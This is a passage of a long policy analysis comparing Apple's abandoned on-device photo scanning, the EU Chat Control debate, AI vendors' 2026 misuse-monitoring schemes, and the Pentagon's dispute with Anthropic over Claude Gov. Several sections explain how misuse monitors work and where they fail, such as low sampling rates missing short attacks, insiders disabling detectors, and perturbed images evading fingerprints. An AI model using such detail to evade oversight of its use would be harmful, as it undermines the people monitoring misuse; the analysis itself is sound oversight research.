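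The same number of known compromises could reflect very different true rates, depending on what share of them victims discover and disclose. Suppose the world has 1,000 interception systems, and three are known to have been compromised over 20 years. If victims discover and disclose every compromise, the rate is 3 in 1,000. If they discover and disclose only one in a hundred, there were really 300 compromises, affecting 30% of the systems if none was compromised more than once.

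Even an accurate count would not show how much an access function adds to the risk. For that, researchers would need to compare similar networks with and without one. Salt Typhoon does not allow this comparison because all US carriers must support wiretaps. The Microsoft and Okta breaches do not allow it either, because neither company built the compromised system for surveillance.

A bank choosing terms for an AI model therefore cannot look up the chance that its vendor's stored conversations will leak, but it can estimate how many one leak or court order would expose. If the bank sends 100,000 conversations a day, a vendor that keeps them for 30 days holds about three million, and one that keeps them for a year holds more than 36 million.

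## Apple's plan to scan photos on the device

Client-side scanning means checking material on the customer's own equipment and collecting only what matches a target, which can limit the data that thieves could steal from a provider or courts could demand. In August 2021 Apple published a detailed design for it. The software would have checked every photo being uploaded to iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse, and Apple would have learned nothing about almost all of the photos. This makes the design the closest precedent for an AI monitor that reads every request and reports only a few.

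Apple announced the plan on 5 August alongside two separate features (New America, *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes*, 2021). Apple held the keys to photos in iCloud at the time, so it could have searched them on its own servers, as other companies did. It argued that its design was more private because the company would learn only about people who had a collection of known abuse images.

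### The path of one photo

The design depended on image fingerprints. Apple's program NeuralHash turned each photo into a number, and a cropped, resized or black-and-white copy would normally get the same number as the original. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes the process:

1. Child-protection organisations send Apple the fingerprints of confirmed abuse images. In the United States these come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).
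2. Apple blinds the list, which means that it scrambles each fingerprint with a secret key. It then ships the list inside the phone's operating system, where the owner cannot read it.
3. Before uploading a photo, the phone calculates its fingerprint and compares it with the blinded list. The phone cannot read the result.
4. The phone puts the fingerprint and a low-resolution copy of the photo into an encrypted "safety voucher", and uploads this with the photo.
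5. Apple's servers can remove the voucher's first layer of encryption only if the photo matches the list. They can remove the second only when the account has about 30 matches.
6. Apple's staff look at the low-resolution copies. If they confirm abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user can appeal.

Step 3 uses a method called private set intersection, which *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes in full. A simplified version needs only the arithmetic of the key exchange described earlier, in which each side raises a number to a secret power, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Suppose Apple's secret power is 6, the phone's is 15, and the listed image's fingerprint is 5.

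| | Photo on the list | Photo not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Photo's fingerprint | 5 | 7 |
| Blinded list entry on the phone (5 to the 6th power) | 8 | 8 |
| Number the phone sends to Apple (fingerprint to the 15th power) | 19 | 14 |
| Key that locks the voucher (blinded entry to the 15th power) | 2 | 2 |
| Key that Apple calculates (number received, to the 6th power) | 2 | 3 |

Apple gets the right key only when the two fingerprints are equal. Apple does not share its secret power with the phone, so the phone cannot check whether 8 is the blinded form of its own photo's fingerprint. Real systems use much larger numbers and extra random values.

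### Any two shares out of three

The second layer uses threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into many shares and lets any sufficiently large group of them recover it. Clipper's designers had instead split each key into two shares, and investigators needed both.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three shares should reveal it. The phone picks a random number, say 4, and adds it to 7 once for the first share, twice for the second and three times for the third. The shares are 11, 15 and 19, which lie on a straight line that starts at 7. Someone with the first and third shares can see that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step, and subtract 4 from 11 to get 7. Someone with only the first share can't do this, because a line through 11 could start anywhere. It would start at 10 if each step were 1, and at 2 if each step were 9. Real schemes again use remainders, so every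 possible secret is equally likely to someone with too few shares.

Each voucher carries one share of the account's key, and Apple can access that share only if the photo matches. The phone makes each share a point on a curve that takes 30 points to determine, so Apple cannot open anything with only 29 shares.

Apple might still have learned something by counting the vouchers whose first layer it could decrypt. The phone would therefore have mixed in dummy vouchers that looked like matches but contained only noise. Apple's servers could not have told the dummies from real matches until the account passed the threshold.

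### One account in a trillion

Apple claimed that its system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. To measure the error rate for single images, Apple (2021) compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's fingerprints and found three false matches. About 500,000 pornographic images of adults produced none. Apple then assumed a rate of one false match per million photos, about 33 times what it had measured.

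At the assumed rate, a library of 100,000 photos has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing a false match. Without a threshold, Apple's staff would have looked at pictures from many innocent people. The chance of thirty false matches in one library is far lower. Even with five million photos, it is well below one in a trillion if each error is an independent accident.

However, errors are not always independent. People often take several nearly identical pictures of the same scene, so if one produces a false match, others may too. An attacker can also produce false matches on purpose. To catch these false matches, Apple planned to use a second, secret fingerprint program on its servers, as well as human reviewers.

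### Collisions, postponement and withdrawal

Apple had already included a version of NeuralHash in iOS 14, and outsiders extracted it within about two weeks. Less than 48 hours after the code appeared online, people had made images whose fingerprints matched that of a different picture they had chosen, and released a tool for making more. People also found two such matches, called collisions, between unrelated photos in ImageNet, a research collection of 14 million images.

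Framing someone would still have been difficult despite the collisions. An attacker would have needed the fingerprint of a listed image, which the blinding hid, and would have had to get about 30 falsely matching images into the victim's library and then past the second program and a reviewer. A group of people with the tool could more plausibly have overwhelmed the reviewers with false alarms. Offenders could also have avoided detection by altering their images. In one study of similar fingerprint programs, nearly invisible changes hid 99.9 percent of the images tested.

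Apple postponed the system in early September 2021, saying it wanted time to gather opinions and make improvements. It dropped the plan in December 2022, telling WIRED that it had consulted experts and that companies could protect children without searching people's private data. In August 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, gave fuller reasons in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and demands to search for other kinds.

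Two years earlier, Apple had answered the second concern by promising to refuse any request to add other images. Apple had designed the safeguards itself, but it no longer considered them sufficient. This does not prove that they would have failed, and the company had commercial reasons to end an unpopular project. Apple kept a feature that detects nudity in images on children's devices. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections*, no sign of a detection leaves the device.

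### A list that can change unseen

Fourteen researchers, 11 of whom had also co-written *Keys Under Doormats*, rejected client-side scanning altogether in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). They argued that Apple's cryptography limited what left the phone but not what the software looked for. The vouchers would have worked the same way if the list had contained photos of a protest. Adding a target required only a new list, and extending the search from photos to text required only a software update.

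Owners could not have read the list to check for new targets. It was unreadable because possessing the images is a crime and because offenders could have used a readable list to test which of their files were safe. An earlier scanner, Green Dam, did have hidden targets. In 2009 China required it on all new PCs and presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

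Apple had planned for this problem. It would include a fingerprint only if at least two organisations under different governments had supplied it, so no single government could add one. It would send the same operating system to everyone and publish a root hash, a short value calculated from the whole list that changes if any entry changes. Owners could compare it with the one on their phones to check that they had the same list as everyone else. An outside auditor could check that every fingerprint had come from at least two such organisations. A reviewer who saw a picture of a protest would not report it.

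Abelson and colleagues found weaknesses in these protections. They noted that friendly governments could cooperate, and asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same fingerprints. Apple had already given in to governments by moving Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company and removing an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

They also described an attack that would work even if the organisations were honest. Someone alters a real abuse image until it has the same fingerprint as a protest photo, then submits the altered image. Both organisations see genuine abuse and approve it, and every phone that holds the protest photo then produces a match. The auditor would find nothing wrong. The matches would still have to pass Apple's second program and its reviewers, but Apple controls both, so a government that wanted the results would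 have to pressure Apple.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, the British officials who had earlier suggested adding investigators to encrypted chats, defended client-side scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), which they wrote in a personal capacity. They accepted that someone might tamper with a list but considered the problem solvable. Child-protection organisations could agree on one worldwide list and publish its root hash, the software could reject any other version, and independent auditors could examine the images themselves, which Apple's audit would not have done. The law currently prevents such an inspection, but Levy and Robinson expected governments to be able to change it.

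Their proposal would make it much harder to secretly add a target to an agreed list. It would not prevent a government from openly ordering a second list, so it does not answer the objection about widening scope.

### Scanning everyone

A wiretap needs a suspect and, in most democracies, a warrant. The average US wiretap also cost $119,000 in 2020, an expense that Abelson and colleagues regard as a protection because it forces the police to choose whom to tap. A scanner on every phone searches everyone without suspicion, and each additional search costs almost nothing. Abelson and colleagues concluded that such scanning amounts to bulk interception and that countries which prohibit bulk interception should prohibit it too.

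Levy and Robinson replied that companies had scanned images on their servers for years and that the scanning had produced results. In 2021 British police carried out more than 6,500 arrests or voluntary interviews after reports from internet companies, and the authorities protected more than 8,700 children. They acknowledged that they could not connect individual reports to convictions. They added that antivirus and fraud-detection programs already examine users' files and sometimes incriminate the user.

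The antivirus comparison is only partly convincing, since people install antivirus software mainly to protect themselves. But Levy and Robinson usefully distinguished users who want to defeat a scanner from users who do not. An offender can modify an app so that it shows the scanner a harmless picture and sends the abuse image separately. A child whom an adult is grooming, or manipulating towards abuse, has no reason to disable a warning, and neither does a bank guarding against stolen logins.

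### The EU's dispute over private messages

Known abuse images are the easiest to find, because a program can compare each image with a list. New abuse images and grooming conversations are not on any list, so a classifier has to detect them. The European Union has been debating which of these searches companies may run.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have required services to scan private messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones. Opponents call it Chat Control. The Council, which represents the member governments, dropped compulsory scanning from its position in November 2025, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. Negotiators have since provisionally excluded encrypted content (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026). This would probably exclude client-side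 scanning too, since its main purpose is to check messages the provider cannot read.

For other messages, an interim law adopted in July 2026 lets companies scan voluntarily until 3 April 2028. The institutions disagree about what should replace it. At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament would limit searches to known images and particular users, and would require prior approval, which German press reports say would come from a judge.

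The two sides failed to agree on private messages in September. The Council's presidency then acknowledged it had no authority from the governments to accept Parliament's targeted orders, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). On 1 December Breyer, a campaigner against the law, publicised a letter in which nearly 600 researchers urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning (*EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, 2026). *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that important points were still open on 2 December, although negotiators were due to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the interim law stays in force.

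### AI monitors have no list to audit

A vendor cannot list every dangerous request in advance, because an attacker can phrase the same request in countless ways. Its detector has to classify previously unseen text, which makes it more like a grooming classifier than like NeuralHash.

This weakens the safeguards that Apple and its defenders relied on. A vendor could publish a root hash of its classifier to prove that all customers have the same one, but customers could not work out from the hash what the classifier flags. They could learn more by testing it. A bank might submit merger documents, complaints about the vendor and staff messages about forming a union, and see which cause an alert. Such tests would reveal a carelessly broad detector, but probably not a deliberately hidden target. Abelson and colleagues warn that an attacker can train a classifier to react to one particular person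 and otherwise behave normally. Unrestricted testing would also help attackers find wording that escapes detection, so vendors have a legitimate reason to limit it.

Classifiers also make more errors than fingerprint matching. Levy and Robinson cite private tests in which PhotoDNA, Microsoft's fingerprint program, made about one false match in 50 billion. They contrast it with a Facebook classifier for detecting spammers and other abusive accounts. When Facebook set the classifier so that 95 percent of the accounts it flagged were abusive, it missed half of the abusive accounts. About 5 percent of all accounts were abusive, which made them far easier to find than a rare attacker among a vendor's business customers.

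A threshold like Apple's would help only with some kinds of AI misuse. It is suited to catching an attacker who tries hundreds of variations of a prompt, but a single request for help with a weapon may be too serious to keep hidden from the vendor until 29 more arrive. Innocent users can also pass a threshold. A security consultant, for example, may ask suspicious-looking questions every working day.

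The objection that everyone is searched applies fully to AI monitoring, but how intrusive the search is depends on where the detector runs. Abelson and colleagues count a system as the user's own device if people intend it to be a private space, regardless of who owns the hardware. A customer that uses the vendor's servers has already sent its text out of that space. A vendor detector that scans records in the customer's own storage is much closer to Apple's scanner.

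Some business customers can negotiate how a vendor monitors them, which iPhone owners could not do with Apple. An owner who disliked Apple's scanner could only stop using iCloud Photos. A large bank can ask for a written list of what the detector looks for, notice before the vendor adds anything, the right to run its own tests, and alerts that go to its own staff first. If the vendor agrees to these terms and then breaks them, the bank can sue or leave. Small firms usually have to accept standard terms, and the employees and clients whose words the detector reads take no part in the negotiation. A secret government order like Britain's to Apple could also override the vendor's promise to notify the bank.

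## Thirty-day retention and its replacements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 large companies negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI over how the vendors could monitor their newest models. Anthropic first required 30 days of storage, in June. By late November both vendors offered an arrangement in which the customer keeps the record and the vendor's software searches it. The two arrangements differ mainly in what the vendor learns from an alert. OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity and can act on them. Anthropic says alerts go to the customer, and it does not require its own staff to review anything.

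### The rule of 9 June

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' storage of all prompts and responses for its "Mythos-class" models and any later models it judges to be similarly capable. The rule covers both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because they share an underlying model, though Fable 5 has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations, so the change affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

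A customer could accept the rule for only part of its work. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that customers can set storage separately for each workspace, a subdivision of their account. A bank could allow storage in its programmers' workspace so they could use Fable 5, and keep ZDR in its lawyers' workspace with an older model. Anthropic's servers would reject any request to Fable 5 from the lawyers' workspace.

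Anthropic said it introduced the rule because some attacks become visible only across many requests, as the 2025 espionage campaign suggested. It called the rule a conservative approach to models whose abilities serve both legitimate and malicious purposes. In September it added that it had not introduced the rule to train on business data.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it. A log records every viewing, and reviewers cannot suppress or change its entries. Software deletes the text after 30 days unless Anthropic's systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. In an advisory, JetStream Security referred customers to an Anthropic white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*, for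 the technical details.

These controls restrain individual employees more than they restrain Anthropic, which runs the log, chooses the reviewers and decides what its classifiers look for. They also would not stop a court order. The exception for flagged text matters most to customers whose legitimate work looks suspicious. A bank's security team testing its own network may trigger a cyberattack classifier, and Anthropic may then keep the conversation long after 30 days.

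### What customers objected to

According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. This overstates the law, since the GDPR regulates storage but does not forbid it. But a bank that has promised its clients not to let another company store their data would still break that promise by using the models under the June rule. The Stack also reported that the rule had deterred some business customers.

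Anthropic gives a milder account, writing that customers generally understood the security value of storage but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that required it. OpenAI used the discontent to promote its alternative, writing in August that other vendors' storage requirements conflicted with many organisations' security obligations. CDO Magazine reported that industry leaders had welcomed OpenAI's approach, and quoted the security chief of Glean, which sells AI tools to businesses.

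On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own replacement and gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. The system did not reach public beta until late November, so for almost three months some customers could use these models with neither the storage Anthropic had called necessary in June nor the system meant to replace it. Anthropic may have judged these customers unlikely to misuse the models, or may have feared losing them to OpenAI. In its announcement, it said only that the interim offer was meant to make the transition smooth.

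CX Today's headline overstates the change. In early December, Anthropic still required 30-day storage for its strongest models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The replacement gives eligible customers another way to meet that requirement.

### Private Safety Processing at OpenAI

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it needs some context over time to detect risks, so it agrees with Anthropic that a detector needs a record. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives OpenAI's example of conversations that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a planned cyberattack.

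*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's setup instructions for the system. Suppose again that a thief has stolen a bank analyst's login and is spending two weeks preparing an attack on another company.

1. Each request goes to OpenAI's servers, where a classifier checks it separately, as under ordinary ZDR.
2. If the classifier refers the request for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's system encrypts the request and the answer. It writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later.
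3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record, but no copy. If the bank has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record.
4. OpenAI's automated systems examine related records together and look for a pattern.
5. If they find one, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.
6. The bank investigates, using its own records. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the account, and the bank can appeal and choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

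The second step determines what the detector can find. If the classifier classifies every request in an attack as harmless, those requests enter the record only when the sampling rule selects them. The detector needs at least two of them to find a pattern. If the thief sends 40 requests and the rule selects 1 percent of requests at random, the chance that the record contains two or more is about 6 percent. At a 10 percent sampling rate, the chance is about 92 percent. A long campaign is much easier to catch, since 3,000 requests would leave about 30 in the record even at 1 percent.

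These percentages are illustrative. OpenAI says in its data documentation that it may keep "a sample of requests" but gives no rate there. It could also sample suspicious accounts more heavily. A low rate leaves less text for a thief to steal but makes short attacks harder to detect.

In another version, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the encrypted record on its own infrastructure. OpenAI can move a customer to this version by giving written notice that a model is no longer eligible for ZDR. It excludes these records from human review "unless required by applicable law". OpenAI wrote in August that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys. If so, they could not obey a legal order to review the text unless the customer helped or OpenAI changed its software. Customers should ask OpenAI which of these would happen.

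OpenAI's exception for possible child abuse images applies under both ZDR and Private Retention, because US law requires the company to report apparent abuse images.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at Anthropic

Anthropic's system stores the bank's requests and the model's answers in the bank's own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems search a "rolling window" of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic does not say that it selects only some requests, so its detector probably has a fuller record than OpenAI's. The detector would therefore have a better chance of connecting the thief's 40 harmless-looking requests, but the bank would have to store far more text.

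Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system responds to a suspicious pattern by creating a "Safety Case", a report that contains neither requests nor answers. The bank's security team can collect the report from the bank's storage or through an API and feed it into the software that gathers its other security alerts. To see what the thief wrote, the team must open the bank's own records. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers.

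When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data within its own environment. A bank using either service must then trust the cloud company to run the detector properly and Anthropic to have designed it well.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate optional protections. A bank that moved the record to its own storage but left human review on would presumably still let Anthropic's reviewers open flagged text, so its compliance officers need to check all three settings.

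The table compares the two systems when a customer stores the record itself and turns on every available protection.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the record | Requests that a classifier refers or a rule samples, with their answers | A rolling window of requests and answers |
| Location | Customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft | Customer's storage at Amazon or Google |
| Key | Customer's key needed as well as OpenAI's | Customer's key |
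| Who runs the detector | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A report without requests or answers |
| What the vendor's staff receive | Category and severity | Not described |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer |
| Who decides on suspension | OpenAI | Not described |

Anthropic may still be able to suspend a customer that misuses the model. The model runs on servers that can refuse requests, and Anthropic keeps classifier results under its older ZDR terms to enforce its usage policy. But its September announcement describes alerts going directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". It does not explain whether anyone at Anthropic learns of an alert that the customer ignores.

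Anthropic warns in its documentation that it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under ZDR. But Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. Anthropic might copy flagged text before that transfer, or the warning might apply only to its older arrangements. The difference matters to a law firm because the flagged conversations might be the ones it most needs to keep confidential.

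### A stolen login

Both systems suit the case of the thief using the analyst's login, because the bank wants to stop the thief as much as the vendor does. The bank can ask the analyst whether the requests are genuine and cancel the login within minutes. The vendor's staff would find it much harder to tell whether the requests are genuine because they cannot read the text.

How quickly the thief is stopped depends on who acts first. If the alert arrives on a Saturday night and nobody at the bank reads it until Monday, the thief has another day and a half. OpenAI could suspend the account on a severe alert without waiting for the bank, but this might also stop the bank's legitimate work, such as automated payment checks. Suspending only the stolen login would be safer, if the alert identifies it.

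The thief's intended victims lose some protection. In the espionage case, Anthropic used its records to identify the organisations under attack and warn them. Under the new arrangements, the bank holds the text that names the targets, and it may hesitate to tell them that someone used its account to attack them. A contract could require the bank to warn them.

Thieves may also spread an attack over several customers' accounts. Anthropic justified the June rule partly by saying it needed to compare activity across accounts. OpenAI's staff could notice that several customers had received the same category of alert in the same week, but they could not see whether the requests came from the same author. Anthropic has not said whether its detector can combine records from different customers' storage. If it cannot, the new system lacks one of the main advantages of central storage.

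### A dishonest employee

If the analyst is the attacker, the bank's interests remain much the same, and large companies already monitor staff for misconduct. With the alerts and the full text, the bank's security team can investigate better than a vendor could, because it knows the analyst's job and can question colleagues.

This fails if the employee controls the monitoring. An administrator who controls the storage, the keys and the alerts could delete the record, revoke the detector's access or mark every alert as resolved. A bank can reduce the risk by giving these powers to different people. The vendor can help by stopping service when the record is broken. Anthropic already rejects requests to its strongest models from workspaces without the required storage, and it could also reject them when its detector loses access.

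The record also gives employers a new way to watch honest staff. Once a company stores every request under its own keys, its managers can search for complaints about themselves as easily as for cyberattacks. The vendors limit what their own software looks for, but those limits do not apply to the customer. Employees are therefore safer from the vendor's staff than under the June rule, but more exposed to their own managers.

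### A dishonest customer

The two systems differ most when the customer's management is behind the misuse, or when criminals set up a company to obtain access. Sending alerts only to such a customer achieves little, and may even help it evade detection by showing which behaviour to avoid. OpenAI's customers also receive full alerts and can learn the same thing from them, but OpenAI at least finds out that something is wrong.

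OpenAI must then decide what to do without seeing the text. Suppose it has 10,000 customers on these terms and ten of them are criminal fronts. In a given month, eight of the ten trigger a severe alert, and so do 5 percent of the honest customers because of errors. About 508 customers would then have severe alerts, and only eight of them, or 1.6 percent, would be fronts. Suspending all 508 would cut off about 500 honest companies.

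Asking for an explanation improves these odds. If 90 percent of the honest customers send text that clears them, about 50 remain alongside the eight fronts, so about 14 percent of the remaining customers are criminal. That justifies closer investigation but not automatic suspension, because an honest law firm might refuse to send privileged text. The calculation assumes that the fronts cannot clear themselves with forged records. OpenAI could guard against forgery by keeping a short fingerprint of each record in its index and checking that the text it receives matches.

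OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer and have its staff read flagged text. But it must first give written notice, which would give a criminal time to stop or move elsewhere. Past requests might still be in the customer's storage, but the customer would control access to them.

Anthropic relies more on steps that do not require alerting its staff. It checks whether an organisation is eligible before granting access, and its classifiers can block dangerous requests immediately. These measures may stop many criminal fronts, but they are weakest against the patterns that Anthropic cited to justify storage. Sending Anthropic a severity score would partly address this weakness without revealing the text. Customers would have to accept that the vendor learns a little about them, as OpenAI's customers already do.

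### How the objections apply

If the text is moved into customers' own storage, a thief who copied OpenAI's index would get no conversations and would have to break into each customer's storage separately. However, the vendor's detector has permission to read many customers' records. An intruder who took control of it could send decryption requests to each customer's key service, and each request would appear legitimate. Customers would have their own logs of these requests and might notice an unusual number.

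The systems are more complex than ordinary storage. The customer has to configure storage, keys, access rules and expiry dates correctly, and some product features fall outside the protection, so failures are more likely to come from an inattentive developer than from a skilled attacker. Under Anthropic's system, a developer who turns on code execution, which lets Claude run programs on Anthropic's servers, creates data that Anthropic may keep for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its servers to block features like this, although they do block some others, including batch jobs and agents that Anthropic hosts. A customer-managed key also disables structured outputs, which force the strongest models' answers into a fixed format.

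Customers must also keep text they might have preferred to delete. A bank with ordinary ZDR needed no 30-day record anywhere, but to use OpenAI's system, it must set its storage so that nothing deletes the records early. The Stack reported that Anthropic's customers could apply their own retention policies, but Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of the rolling window. The text is now in the customer's files, so a court can order the customer to preserve and produce it.

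Customer-held storage still protects conversations from compelled access better than storage with the vendor does. A court that wanted the bank's conversations would normally have to ask the bank, which could object before disclosing anything. ChatGPT users had no practical opportunity to object in the copyright case against OpenAI. The bank's vendor could hand over its index and alerts, but not the text. A government with broader powers might instead order the vendor to change its software so that it exports what it reads, and customer-held storage would not prevent that.

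Neither system technically prevents the vendor from widening the scope of its searches. Anthropic names cyber and biological weapons and stolen credentials only as examples, and OpenAI's announcement describes general patterns of risk without a fixed list of categories. A customer that wants a complete list would have to negotiate one. The customer can also watch for alerts in unfamiliar categories, but it would miss a hidden search that produced no alert.

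Attackers can avoid both systems by using an open-weight model, or an older Claude model that the rule does not cover. Monitoring a particular model achieves less as unmonitored models catch up with it. But Anthropic explains only how it adds a model to its list, not how it would remove one, and Fable 5 was still on the list six months after the rule began. A published test for removing models would spare customers the rule's burden once most of its benefit has gone.

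Both companies have publicly described their systems, so the systems are much less secret than Clipper's cipher. Outsiders can find weaknesses in the published rules, such as the dependence on sampling, but they cannot tell from a description how often the detectors err or whether the software in use matches the description. Sealed hardware that identifies the software it runs could help outsiders check the match, but not the error rate.

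### Storage bills and investigative work

Anthropic does not charge for its system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage, for each read and write, and for moving data out. If a bank has 100,000 plain-text conversations a day of 50 kilobytes each, a 30-day record takes up 150 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store at typical cloud prices. Costs would be higher for long agent tasks, which generate much more text, and for a detector that rereads the whole record every day, which would read each conversation about 30 times. Even so, storage costs are unlikely to determine whether a large bank adopts the system.

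Investigating alerts costs more, because keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four employees working 40 hours a week each. A large bank already has such a team and can add AI alerts to its work, but a small law firm might have to hire a security company, whose staff would read privileged text. Vendor review might be safer for that firm, although banks rejected it because their own people had the necessary clearance.

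Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point about OpenAI's system in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. The alerts also don't replace a company's own forensic record, the evidence it would need to reconstruct an incident. If a bank stores only the requests OpenAI selects, its record may lack the thief's first steps.

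### Availability and outside assessments

OpenAI began introducing its system in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI has published the technical white paper it had promised for that month, and its documentation refers customers to the paper. Customers still need OpenAI's approval and must meet additional technical requirements. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic's system had entered public beta. Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying does not guarantee access. Support for Microsoft's platform had not arrived by late November. Neither system was therefore open to every business customer, and most experience with them is very recent.

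Independent commentators have focused on the designs. Gogia considered OpenAI's entirely feasible, because security teams have long worked with derived signals, but thought verification would be difficult. In August he summarised the dispute, saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. The system Anthropic announced in September also lets the customer hold the case. Flags go directly to the customer, and the announcement does not mention Anthropic's staff receiving the flags' category or severity.

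Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told the same outlet that such systems might make it easier for banks and hospitals to adopt AI, depending on the details and on regulators' guidance. Gogia and Kaushik were commenting on OpenAI's preview, before customers had much experience with the finished product. The customer endorsements in Anthropic's announcement do not measure how much misuse its system catches.

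The companies' announcements and data documentation don't include detection rates, false-alarm rates, or the number of accounts suspended. Without these figures, a bank cannot tell whether to expect one false alarm a day or a hundred. OpenAI could also publish how often customers win their appeals, which would indicate how reliable its severity scores are. Anthropic should first disclose what happens when a customer receives a serious alert and does nothing.

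## Models on classified military networks

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic and signed an agreement with OpenAI that gave the vendor more access to its deployed models than Anthropic had. Anthropic's Claude ran on classified systems that Anthropic could neither see into nor control. OpenAI agreed on 27 February to provide its models through a cloud service, with security-cleared OpenAI staff and safety software that OpenAI would run.

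The dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms, but the government defended its decision partly by citing what Anthropic might do to its models. The court records therefore describe in unusual detail what a vendor can still do once its model runs on an isolated network.

### How Claude reaches a classified system

Anthropic has supplied models to classified US networks since June 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for these models allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

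Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, explained the technical arrangement in a sworn declaration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the main steps:

1. Anthropic trains a model and delivers it to the department or one of its main contractors.
2. Cloud companies and the department test the model with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.
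3. The department approves the model and puts it into use. From then on the model does not change.
4. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.
5. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests.

Claude Gov includes a small monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy is therefore only a contractual promise, and Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it or detect a breach.

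Anthropic repeated these points to the federal appeals court in Washington in April. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch". Some Anthropic engineers with security clearances may work on deployed models, but only the department can give them access, and it supervises their work.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the government had not contradicted Anthropic's declaration, even though it controls the systems and had strong reason to do so. Its silence matters because Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing itself as powerless. The declaration's account applies only to this kind of deployment. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangement.

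### From contract terms to a supply-chain risk

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

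Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth made the formal designation, which lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or spying. The department set a 180-day deadline for removing Claude.

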